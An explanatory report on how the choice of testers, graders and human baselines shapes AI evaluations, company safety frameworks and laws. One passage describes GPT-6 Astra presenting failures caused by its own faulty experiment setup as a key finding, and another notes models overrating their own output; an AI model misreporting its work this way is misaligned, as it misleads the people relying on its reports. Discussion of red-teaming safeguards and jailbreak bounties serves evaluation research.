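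To measure that, researchers could give intensive training in using AI for the task to a random subset of participants. They could also recruit both novices and trained biologists, and compare all four combinations of biological knowledge and AI skill. An open contest would cost less, and Anthropic's public challenge found exceptional users this way to test its filters. But a contest to plan a biological attack would mean giving strangers a model without safeguards, so testers have to find the best users by selecting and training them.

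Such trials are slow. The novice trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether faster tests still predict what people can do with AI. By the time each trial ends, developers will usually have replaced the models it tested.

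## How do grades and human baselines depend on who supplies them?

In most of the tests described so far, something other than the evaluator's opinion settles the result, such as whether a judge names the right text, an attack works, or cells grow in a dish. But a grader's opinion is often the result itself. When two graders disagree about a report, the tester can't always look up who was right, so the score depends partly on who the graders are.

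### Graders who know the work

In autumn 2026, the research group Epoch AI graded models on tasks from its own work. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded each task against a written list of requirements, based on the standards it expects of its employees.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work if an employee had submitted it. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, so the results somewhat understate how useful the models are to Epoch.

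Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. But in the November round of Epoch's own tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, so even within one organisation the verdict depended on whether the models were compared with an employee or a contractor.

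A gap of 17 points may matter more than it seems. If a piece of work had ten requirements and a model met each one independently, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time at 65% per requirement, and about 14% of the time at 82%. Real requirements aren't independent, but it's still hard to tell from an average of partly finished work how often someone could use the work as it stands.

The index and the hand grades probably measure different things. Hong and colleagues at Epoch note that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, while the models in their October round did worst on open-ended tasks that call for judgement. Luck may also contribute. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, an average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. A measured gap of 17 points would then be compatible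 with a true gap anywhere from almost zero to 34 points. The hand grades also reflect Epoch's own standards, and a newspaper or a law firm might rank the two models differently.

### Mistakes that only some graders notice

In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget, the limit on how much text they could produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher would see a flaw in the setup, but a reader who had never run such an experiment might well give the report extra credit for a surprising discovery. Persuadees were similarly poor at spotting false claims, so lay graders who reward answers for containing many facts could prefer the worse of two answers.

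When an answer's quality depends on facts, adding lay graders is a poor substitute for using a more knowledgeable one. Suppose a medical answer contains four serious errors. A specialist has an 80% chance of noticing each one, a lay reader has a 20% chance, and both approve the answer if they notice none. If each error is noticed independently, the specialist approves the answer 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of the time, and the lay reader approves it 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time. Averaging over a thousand lay readers gives a very precise estimate of that 41%, but it doesn't bring the approval rate closer to zero, the correct rate for an answer with four serious errors.

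Pooling what the lay readers noticed would work better than averaging their grades. A group of ten has an 89% chance of including someone who notices a given error. But somebody then has to separate the real errors from the false alarms, which again takes knowledge of the subject.

Lay graders can also give lower grades than experts. They may mark down a correct answer because it contradicts something they believe, or because it is hard to follow. If the answer is meant for patients, being hard to follow is a valid reason for a lower grade, and specialists may be worse than lay graders at judging this.

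### When there is no right answer

Epoch also asked models to design a graphic and gave them many examples of its style. Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. Whether a chart is too cluttered is partly a factual question, since a tester could time how quickly readers find the main number, but it is also partly a matter of taste, and a designer elsewhere might disagree without being mistaken.

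Food is a purer case. *TasteBench* (2026) measures how well AI models predict what people think of foods. Its human data come from 627 untrained tasters, who each rated some of the products in a category over two days. The tasters agreed very little, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.077, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers scored each taster by how often that person ranked two products in the same order as the average of everyone else. The median taster agreed with that average 65% of the time, and a quarter agreed no more than 50% of the time. By this measure, the "best" taster is the one with the most typical preferences. A chef with a fine but unusual palate would score badly, though nobody could call the chef wrong. A best-evaluator standard makes little sense here unless whoever runs the test first decides whose taste the product has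 to satisfy.

### Safety labels that divide people

Safety ratings depend on both facts and values. A chemist will judge better than most people the factual question of whether a set of instructions would produce a poison. It is harder to settle whether a joke demeans someone, because the targets of a stereotype and outsiders tend to rate the same words differently.

An average can hide such a split. Suppose a chatbot's answer describes a group to which 10 of 100 raters belong. Eight of those 10 call the answer harmful, and so do 9 of the other 90. Overall, 17% of raters call it harmful, so a majority vote labels it safe. A random panel of five from a large population with the same make-up would have a 59% chance of including nobody from the group.

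The usual agreement statistics may not reveal the problem. Two randomly chosen members of the group would give the same label 68% of the time, and two outsiders 82% of the time, but a member and an outsider would agree only 26% of the time. Because most random pairs consist of two outsiders, agreement across all pairs is still about 72%, which looks acceptable. The tester would see the problem only by comparing agreement within groups with agreement between them.

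Experts can disagree too. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) uses a dataset in which four experts assessed the emotional support that language models gave to queer young people. Pairs of experts gave the same answer 69% of the time, compared with about a third expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may come from carelessness and some from real differences of opinion about what good support is. Asking the same experts again a few weeks later would help separate the two, because careless answers tend to change more than considered ones.

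### More answers or more graders?

A tester with money for 1,000 grades could have one person grade each of 1,000 answers, or ten people grade each of 100. Suppose a different person supplies every grade. The standard error of the model's average score is then

√((A² + G² ÷ K) ÷ N)

where N is the number of answers, K is the number of graders per answer, A is the standard deviation in quality between answers, and G is the standard deviation between graders of the same answer. If A and G are both 20 points, 1,000 answers with one grade each give a standard error of 0.9 points. With 100 answers and ten grades each, it rises to 2.1 points. For a model's average score, a tester should therefore buy more answers.

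That plan can't reveal which answers divide people, because each answer has only one grader. Even five raters per answer are too few. If an answer offends 40% of the public, at most one of five raters would complain about a third of the time, and the tester might dismiss a single complaint as one person's sensitivity. With fifty raters per answer, the tester could estimate the share offended to within about 7 percentage points, but 1,000 grades would then cover only 20 answers.

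The number of graders needed also depends on how much they agree. If two graders' scores correlate at r, a tester needs about 9 × (1 − r) ÷ r graders for their average to reach a reliability of 0.9. A reliability of 1 would mean that a second panel of the same size would give identical rankings. The table applies this formula to agreement figures from Calderon and colleagues and, in the last row, to the alpha from *TasteBench*, treated as a correlation.

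| What people graded | Graders | Agreement | Graders needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of skin lesions | Skilled | 0.77 | 3 |
| Summaries written by AI | Experts | 0.74 | 4 |
| Star ratings implied by restaurant reviews | Crowd workers | 0.67 | 5 |
| Quality of prompts | Skilled | 0.41 | 13 |
| Foods | Untrained tasters | 0.08 | 108 |

An average of 108 tasters would be reliable, but it would describe a palate that hardly any of them have.

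Using the same few graders for every answer can also bias the scores, because a strict grader marks every answer low. If strictness varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of three graders will typically be off by about 6 points, however many answers they grade. This matters most when the tester compares a score with a fixed pass mark. When the same people grade two models, their general strictness cancels out of the difference.

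### How to test an AI grader against people

Human grading is slow and expensive, so developers and researchers often have a language model do it. The *alternative annotator test* of Calderon and colleagues checks whether a model can replace human graders. It requires at least three people and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items that they have all graded.

1. Set one person aside. On each item, compare the AI's grade and that person's grade with the grades of the remaining people, and record which is closer.
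2. Calculate the share of items on which the AI was at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person was at least as close as the AI. Ties count towards both shares.
3. Subtract an allowance from the person's share, because the AI is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the people are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled workers and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
4. Test whether the AI's share is significantly higher than what remains. If it is, the AI has "won" against that person.
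5. Repeat this for everyone, with a correction for running several tests. The AI passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose an expert is closer to the others on 30 of 100 items, the AI is closer on 20, and they tie on 50. Ties count for both, so the expert's share is 80% and the AI's is 70%. After the 20-point allowance, the AI needs to beat 60%. Its 10-point margin isn't statistically significant with 100 items (p ≈ 0.08). With 200 items and the same proportions, it would be (p ≈ 0.02), and the AI would pass if its results against the other experts were similar. With a 10-point allowance, the AI would only match the 70% threshold, leaving no margin to detect.

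The AI in this example is worse than the expert, so a pass means it is good enough for its price. To claim that an AI outperforms people, Calderon and colleagues would set the allowance to zero. When they varied the allowance for four models, the models failed on nearly every dataset at values below 0.05 and passed on nearly every one at values above 0.3. The allowance is also largest for experts, so an AI can fall further short of the people it would replace and still pass when those people are better.

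Calderon and colleagues tested six models from the period of GPT-4o on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on eight of them. With simple instructions, no model passed on AI-written summaries or comparisons of chatbot conversations, both graded by experts. In a smaller test on the summaries, with three experts and 100 items, three models passed after seeing four examples of human grades. Better instructions can therefore change whether a model passes, and newer models might do better on all these tasks.

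### The people an AI grader has to match

The AI's score in this test depends on how well the people agree, so careless graders make the test easier to pass. When GPT-4o classified how pairs of words are related, it matched the majority label only 38% of the time but passed because two people agreed only 33% of the time. On the chatbot comparisons, it matched the majority 68% of the time but didn't beat any of the three experts, even with twice the allowance. The chatbot dataset was smaller, which makes a win harder to establish, although Calderon and colleagues' simulations suggest that more items would not have been enough.

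Calderon and colleagues' measure also treats the majority's view as correct. They prove that the ideal AI grader under this measure always predicts the human graders' majority vote, or their mean if the grades are numbers. An AI would therefore lose marks for noticing a real error that most of the graders had missed, or for agreeing with the minority who found a joke offensive. This is why they recommend using experts wherever possible, though for questions of offence, including the people concerned may matter more than expertise.

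A weak grader can also pass by giving the top score about as often as people do. Experts gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency with the original text. Mistral-v3, a small open model, gave it about as often and passed on consistency, even though its scores across all the qualities had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. The other models gave the top score about 30% of the time and did much worse. A grader that always gave the top score would agree with these experts 89% of the time but never find a bad summary. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to the rarer grades when scores are this uneven.

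Each quality needs its own test, because a model that passes on one may fail on another. On images of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On support for queer young people, all the models passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the ten qualities. Those four tended to need more emotional intelligence or understanding of the context.

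When only one expert is available, Calderon and colleagues treat that expert's grades as correct and ask whether the AI matches them more closely than non-experts do. Suppose the AI agrees with the expert on 75% of items, lay graders agree on 65%, and a second expert would have agreed on 85%. A tester who compared the AI only with lay graders would learn that it is a good replacement for them, but not that it is a poor replacement for the second expert.

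In Epoch's November test, the models preferred their own output to better human work, so an AI grader that agrees with human graders on other writers' texts may still overrate its own.

### Which human does the AI have to beat?

Human baselines, such as the persuaders an AI has to beat, involve the same choice in a simpler form, because the same score can put an AI above the average person and below the best expert.

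*TasteBench* uses the median taster as its human baseline. Its best model put pairs of foods in the same order as the panel 66.1% of the time, compared with 65.0% for the median taster. The ceiling was about 82.5%, based on how well two halves of the panel agreed. On a larger set of pairs, the model reached 68.3%, about as good as the average of two tasters. The model did better than the median human, but that is a low standard when people agree so little.

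*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets a much higher baseline. Despite the similar name, it uses eight open-ended AI research problems to measure research taste, meaning how well someone designs experiments and interprets the results. The participant, an AI or a human, describes an experiment, a fixed coding agent carries it out, and the cycle repeats until the participant has used 40 hours on a single AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The baseline for each problem is the best expert attempt.

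The main measure is how many times less computing the AI needs than the best expert to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much. Its final results were only about 14% better than the experts', measured from a simple starting solution. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra also scored above 1, at 1.7 and 1.6, but their ranges included 1.

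The older Opus 4.8 scored 0.84, below the best expert. If a typical expert needed one and a half times as much computing as the best one, Opus 4.8 would score about 1.26 against the typical expert. A reporter could then truthfully describe the model as better or worse than human experts, depending on which expert was the baseline.

The "best" human score also depends on how many people tried. If each expert took one problem, there were three experts per problem on average. The best of three people chosen at random from a field outperforms about 75% of it on average, while the best of 30 would outperform about 97%. On the other hand, each baseline is the single best attempt at a problem, which may have been lucky, while each model's score is an average over six attempts per problem. The baseline also combines different people's successes, so it may be higher than any one expert would score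 across all eight problems.

Working conditions affected the comparison too. The software that checked experiments rejected an average of 5.6 proposals per expert attempt and 0.5 per attempt by Opus 5.5, mostly because the experts had described their experiments too vaguely. Rejected proposals used no computing time, and rejections became rarer as the experts got used to the system. Each expert attempt cost about $9,100, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5, so a comparison at equal cost might put the model further ahead.

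A model that beats the best expert overall can still be worse at part of the job. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

*TasteVal* also gave researchers feedback on how good each solution was, which real research seldom does. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts never faced the harder version. Clear feedback may help explain why a model could outperform the best expert in *TasteVal* in October while no model could satisfy Epoch's staff in November. In Epoch's tasks, the models had to work out what a good result would look like.

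## What do company frameworks and laws require of evaluators?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a written framework for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. On the whole, these frameworks describe the people who might misuse a model in more detail than the people who test it. A rule that requires a developer to test its models leaves a lot open if it doesn't also specify who does the testing. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation, including the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

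### Whose abilities count

Each framework contains *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model needs extra precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two for each type of risk, called High and Critical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last revised in April, divide the risks differently. The table shows whose abilities the main thresholds refer to.

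| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| New biological or chemical weapons | An expert, or the model working alone | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | No separate threshold |
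| Cyberattacks | No particular user | No threshold | No particular user |
| Automated AI research | A mid-career engineer (High) or a superhuman scientist (Critical) | All the company's research scientists and engineers | Any Google team that works on improving AI |

OpenAI's "novice" has some training, and seems close to someone with what Anthropic calls a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The novices in published uplift trials often had less training than this, so even if a trial finds that AI barely helps them, it might still help the better-trained people described in the companies' thresholds.

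Google DeepMind describes attackers by their resources. If "resources" means money and equipment, its threshold covers a trained virologist with a small budget but may not cover a rich amateur. OpenAI's wording would cover the amateur only if they had some relevant training, regardless of their wealth.

Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is the hardest to test directly. A model meets it if it could replace one of the few specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide, whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. The team in Anthropic's example has millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from leading programmes. Nobody can recruit dozens of such teams and assign half of them to work without AI, so the company has to use smaller tests to infer whether a model meets the threshold.

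Uplift also depends on what people could do without the model. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. The control group in an uplift trial usually has today's internet, which may be more helpful than the internet of 2021, so such a trial could measure less uplift than OpenAI's definition would imply.

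### Different human baselines for the same job

For AI research, the companies compare models with very different people. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold if it helps as much as giving each OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic asks whether models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost. Google DeepMind asks whether a model could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

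A model that outperformed 95 of 100 researchers would easily beat the typical one, but it might still fail to replace the whole staff if the other five did work it couldn't do. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's wording therefore comes close to a best-evaluator standard for human baselines. A stricter test in red-teaming usually favours caution, but a threshold based on beating the best humans can delay precautions because a model is less likely to trigger them.

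All three companies also have thresholds based on the pace of progress, which don't require a panel of human researchers or a choice between typical and exceptional ones. The second way to meet Anthropic's threshold is for the rate of progress to double, plausibly because of automated research. If progress normally brought a ninefold gain in a year, a doubled rate would bring two years' worth in one, or an 81-fold gain. The company compares the current pace with what it would expect without significant AI contributions, and with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without them. It still has to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI.

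### How many people have to succeed?

A threshold can specify a group of people without specifying which statistic to use for the group, such as the average or the best result. Suppose a model enables 3 of 100 people with basic training to make a known biological threat, and none of them could have done so without it. The average person has gained little, but three people can now make the threat. OpenAI's High threshold refers to "meaningful" assistance that enables novices to create a threat, but it doesn't specify what share of them would have to succeed.

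Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds come closer to specifying a statistic, because they refer to additional *expected harm*. In principle, this is the extra chance of each possible attack times the damage it would do, summed over everyone who might attempt one. Suppose a model raises the chance of an attack by one in ten million for each of a million amateurs, or by one in a thousand for each of 100 specialists. Either way, it adds 0.1 expected attacks. But if each specialist's attack would do ten times as much damage, the second case adds ten times as much expected harm.

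Expected harm is therefore a kind of average that can give a lot of weight to a few exceptional people, but only if the developer has some idea of what they could achieve. A trial that includes none of them won't show this, and the framework acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

OpenAI once had a persuasion threshold that was clearer about how many people a model must convince. As Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the Critical level in the first version required a model to be able to "convince almost anyone" to act on certain beliefs. Meeting that threshold depends on persuading the most resistant people as well as the typical person. The AI that out-persuaded champion debaters fell far short of this even on the milder task of changing people's minds about a policy, where it won over about half of those who had been opposed.

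OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not meet the company's criteria for severe harm. Mowshowitz found that argument unconvincing. Google DeepMind has kept an exploratory threshold for manipulation, which a model meets only if it "systematically and substantially" changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It is unclear from this wording whether a large effect on a vulnerable minority would meet the threshold.

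### How hard testers have to try

The frameworks are more specific about elicitation. OpenAI wants its tests to approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". Its testers use the model's most capable settings, a version that rarely refuses, and the best available software for helping it complete tasks. OpenAI treats each result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may later find a better way to use it.

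Google DeepMind similarly warns that outsiders may put much more effort into getting dangerous performance from a model than its own testers do, so evaluations should be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect other groups to try significantly harder than Google does.

Anthropic's 2024 policy required testing to match the efforts expected of potential adversaries, but the current policy has no equivalent rule. Anthropic now prefers to require strong arguments for safety, because it says it can't specify in advance which evaluations will be decisive. This makes it easier to replace outdated tests, but harder for outsiders to object that a particular test was too weak.

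Strong elicitation doesn't guarantee skilled participants, because a developer could run a trial with the best model and software and still recruit people who use them badly. Under OpenAI's framework, routine capability tests are automated, so they may involve no human evaluators. Expert red-teaming and laboratory studies belong to a second category, called "deep dives", which OpenAI uses when it wants more evidence.

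For safeguards, OpenAI suggests measuring red-teamers' "success per resources", which is again ambiguous. Suppose ten red-teamers have 30 hours each. One breaks the system after 6 hours and stops, while the other nine use all their time and fail. The pool needed 276 hours for one success, but the best red-teamer needed only 6. The first figure reflects the cost of hiring similar people to break the system, while the second better reflects the risk from an attacker who already has the best red-teamer's skill.

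Anthropic has set itself the more demanding goal of making its internal red-teamers better at finding possible jailbreaks than all the participants in its *bug bounty* programmes combined. These programmes pay outsiders to report weaknesses. A large crowd is hard to match even if each member is mediocre. If each of 100 participants independently has a 3% chance of finding a particular flaw, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of them finds it. Each member of a five-person internal team would need about a 46% chance for the team to do as well. The goal is one of Anthropic's planned precautions for models that can automate AI research, so it doesn't show how good the company's red-teamers are today.

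### Who decides whether a model has crossed the line

At all three companies, insiders make the final decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can overrule it. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. Google DeepMind assigns the decision to an "appropriate governance function".

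These decisions can involve a lot of judgement, as they did for OpenAI's Astra model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. By 1 September, OpenAI had more evidence and announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

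The threshold concerns what a model can do with tools, so no sample of users had to succeed for Astra to reach this level. An automated test with no human participants can still depend on a few skilled people, because engineers choose the tools and targets, and experts interpret the results.

Anthropic's policy is unusually specific about the qualifications of outside reviewers. They must have significant experience with evaluations of dangerous capabilities and understand how these evaluations can mislead. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff, and the trust must approve them. Anthropic requires an outside review only when the trust requests one, or when a published risk report both omits important information and covers models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

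These qualifications apply to people who check the company's reasoning. The policy has no comparable list for uplift trial participants or red-teamers. A highly qualified reviewer could notice that a trial used too few people, but couldn't work out what a better group would have achieved.

OpenAI's framework provides for outside testing only if it is available and feasible. In November 2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangements include a secure workspace, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a process for resolving disputes. OpenAI is also due to revise the framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised changes covering both training and release.

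### The European Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains much more about evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but the Code gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models.

The Code requires evaluation teams to have technical skill and knowledge of the risk they are studying. A member might qualify by having a PhD or equivalent research experience, having developed a widely used evaluation, or having three years of relevant work experience. The developer must give the team enough time and adequate access to the model, information, computing power and engineering support. The Code gives 20 working days as a guide in most cases. A minimum period can matter, since no one fully succeeded in Anthropic's week-long public challenge until the last two days.

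The Code also requires elicitation to at least match what relevant misusers could realistically do. Asking a model a few simple questions is therefore not enough if the likely misuser would spend weeks adapting it. But the developer has to decide which misusers are relevant. If its risk scenario involves only amateurs, tests that match amateurs' efforts may satisfy the rule but miss what an expert could do.

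Outside evaluators must be independent and suitably qualified. Developers don't need to use them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. A shortage of skilled evaluators can therefore excuse a developer from outside evaluation, and that shortage may be greatest for the newest risks.

Even the Code's detailed rules mostly concern the people who design and run an evaluation. A team of experienced scientists could run an excellent trial with a dozen ordinary students and report only the students' average score. Under the Code, the scientists' qualifications would be clear, but the result would still depend on the students' ability.

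METR (2025) published a template for companies that need to write a safety framework. It draws mainly on the Code, and secondarily on SB 53 and existing company policies. METR warns that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels, so a company could copy it carefully and still have inadequate tests.

### State laws and official guidance

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and use outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how far outsiders were involved. The law doesn't set a minimum skill level for those evaluators or require developers to report how many people took part.

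The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes "expert-level assistance" with weapons that could cause mass casualties. "Expert-level" here describes the help a model gives, and a trial with only novices might not reveal that help.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Outsiders can see what a company has promised in its published framework, and an audit can check whether it kept those promises. But a company that never promised to use skilled evaluators could pass such an audit without using any.

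Official guidance pays more attention to attackers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of AI Systems* (2025) asks developers to specify, before judging the evidence, which attackers their safeguards must withstand. Draft guidance on misuse from the US standards body NIST also starts with plausible attackers and their aims. Neither sets one level of attacker skill for every test. That is sensible, since a phishing scam and a biological weapon require different abilities, but it leaves developers to decide how skilled an attacker to assume, which is the most important choice.

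The table compares the texts that give the most detail about evaluators or attackers.

| Text | Skill or resources specified | Pool statistic implied | Required disclosure about the evaluator pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Novices and experts for biology | None, though elicitation should match the high end expected of attackers | Scope of testing, but not participants' number or skill |
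| Anthropic's policy | People with basic training, and well-resourced teams | None for uplift; the combined results of bounty participants for its red-teaming goal | Evaluations and results, but not participants' number or skill |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Actors with low to medium resources | Expected harm across possible attackers | None; it may share details of evaluations with governments |
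| EU Code | Qualified evaluation teams, and elicitation that matches relevant misusers | None | Evaluators' access and resources, reported to the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Expert-level help from the model | None | How far outside evaluators were involved |

### What a system card can tell a reader

Developers often publish more than these texts require. For example, Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists wrote virus-recovery procedures. It gives the biologists' training, the number who used each model, the time they were allowed, and their average and best results.

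The policy doesn't set a pool statistic, such as the average or the best result, for these trials. In the card, Anthropic judges the virus trial by an average and the catastrophe-planning trial by its best plan.

The virus trial can't show how reliable its best biologist was, because each biologist wrote one procedure. The best procedure had only two critical failures, which could reflect skill, luck or an easier approach. If Anthropic had asked each of the three best biologists to write a second procedure for a different virus, the results would have given some evidence of whether they could repeat their lead.

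Readers also cannot apply the result directly to either of Anthropic's current thresholds for biological weapons. The participants had more training than the people in the first threshold and far fewer resources than the team in the second threshold, which Anthropic reworded a month after publishing the card. One biologist writing for sixteen hours is a poor proxy for a programme with millions of dollars, a laboratory and several scientists who can correct each other's mistakes.

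## Which standard fits which decision?

Laws and company frameworks mostly don't specify whose results should count, so the people who rely on a test usually have to decide.

### The case for the best evaluator

The strength of a claim that nobody can do something depends on the skill of the most capable person who has tried, because a single success disproves it. For example, a filter doesn't block weapons instructions if one person gets them past it, and a machine isn't indistinguishable from a human if one judge can reliably spot it.

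A method that takes a specialist a month to find may take someone else five minutes to copy. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure devices, calls the scaling of attacks on connected devices "catastrophic". When a method is easy to copy, the specialist's result predicts what ordinary people will soon be able to do.

Testing against a best-evaluator standard is never finished, because a better evaluator may always exist. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) cites a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of producing a particular output, some sufficiently long prompt will make it do so. Taken literally, a best-evaluator standard would fail every such model.

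Bullwinkel and colleagues, who test AI products at Microsoft, draw on the economics of computer security to argue that a defender should aim to make an attack cost far more than the attacker would gain from it. If breaking a system takes $50,000 of skilled work and yields $5,000, few thieves will bother, even though an expert could succeed. Testers can then use the best evaluator's result to estimate the cost of an attack, and stop when that cost is high enough. This works less well against people who want to do harm for its own sake, and it assumes that the second attacker has to pay as much as the first.

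### The case for the average evaluator

The mean is the right number for predicting totals. If 2% of users misread a chatbot's medical advice, about 20,000 of a million users will misread it. This forecast doesn't require knowing which users are careful, and the most perceptive user's score doesn't help with it.

Averages are also easier to reproduce. Suppose two testers each recruit 400 people at random from the same population, half of whom can do the task. The success rates they measure will usually be within 7 percentage points of each other. If the verdict instead depends on whether a sample includes anyone from the top one in a thousand, each sample has a 33% chance of including such a person. There is then a 44% chance that exactly one tester finds one and the two reach opposite verdicts.

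An average predicts results only for people like those in the test, and attackers and victims are rarely a random sample. Attackers are self-selected, look for the weakest target and keep whatever method works. Fraudsters look for people who are easy to deceive. Testers can partly correct for this by weighting each group by how often its members will encounter the system and how much harm could follow. But they can only weight the groups that took part, and the weights will be wrong if a successful method spreads after the test ends.

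### Three questions

Most cases come down to three questions:

1. Whose judgement or skill operates where the harm occurs?
2. Can other people copy one success?
3. Which mistake costs more, passing a bad system or failing a good one?

The choice of standard depends on whom to test and how much weight an exceptional result deserves. An expert's ability to spot a fake message, for example, doesn't protect a customer who reads it alone at home. If a success depends on talent that is hard to pass on, the tester needs to know how many people have that talent, but if anyone can copy the success, it's enough that one person achieved it.

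The third sets how much evidence the decision needs. Let L be the cost of releasing a dangerous system, H the cost of holding back a safe one, and p the probability that the system is dangerous. Holding it back is the better choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means when

p > H ÷ (H + L)

If a wrong release is 99 times as bad as a wrong delay, the developer should wait whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. One expert's unexplained success could easily justify waiting. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and one such success shouldn't be enough.

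The table applies the questions to four decisions.

| Decision | Whose skill matters | Can one success spread? | Costlier mistake | Suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI imitation fool fraud victims? | The people fraudsters contact | Yes, fraudsters can reuse a script | Missing the danger | Average for each group of targets |
| Do safeguards stop serious misuse? | The attackers | Often | Passing a weak safeguard | Best evaluators, with a stated budget |
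| Can AI shift public opinion? | The campaign and its audience | Yes, a campaign can reuse a message | Depends on the stakes | Best message, average audience |
| Is a product good enough to sell? | Its intended users | Rarely relevant | Often similar | Average user, plus expert checks |

For fraud, the average should be taken over people who resemble the likely targets. Suppose a fraudster uses an AI voice to call 100,000 people. Of these, 90,000 have a 0.2% chance of sending money, and 10,000 who are lonely or confused have a 5% chance. The expected number of victims is 180 in the larger group and 500 in the smaller one, so a tenth of the targets account for nearly three-quarters of the victims. Testing only people from the larger group would give an estimate of 200 victims instead of 680. The best evaluator's performance matters only if that person or program is checking the calls, for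 example if a phone company screens them with a detector.

For safeguards against serious misuse, all three answers usually favour the best evaluators. But if the worst result of a jailbreak is that a chatbot swears at the person who tricked it, the average user's experience is a better guide to whether the company should spend more on filters.

A test of mass persuasion should average over the audience but use the campaign's best message. Every vote counts equally, so the average effect on the audience determines the total, and a shift of 1 percentage point among 10 million voters is 100,000 votes. But a campaign can try a hundred messages and send everyone the one that works best, so averaging over messages will underestimate its effect. Testers should instead pick the best message with one group of people and measure its effect on another. If the concern is that a few people will lose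 their savings or their health, the fraud example is a better model than the election.

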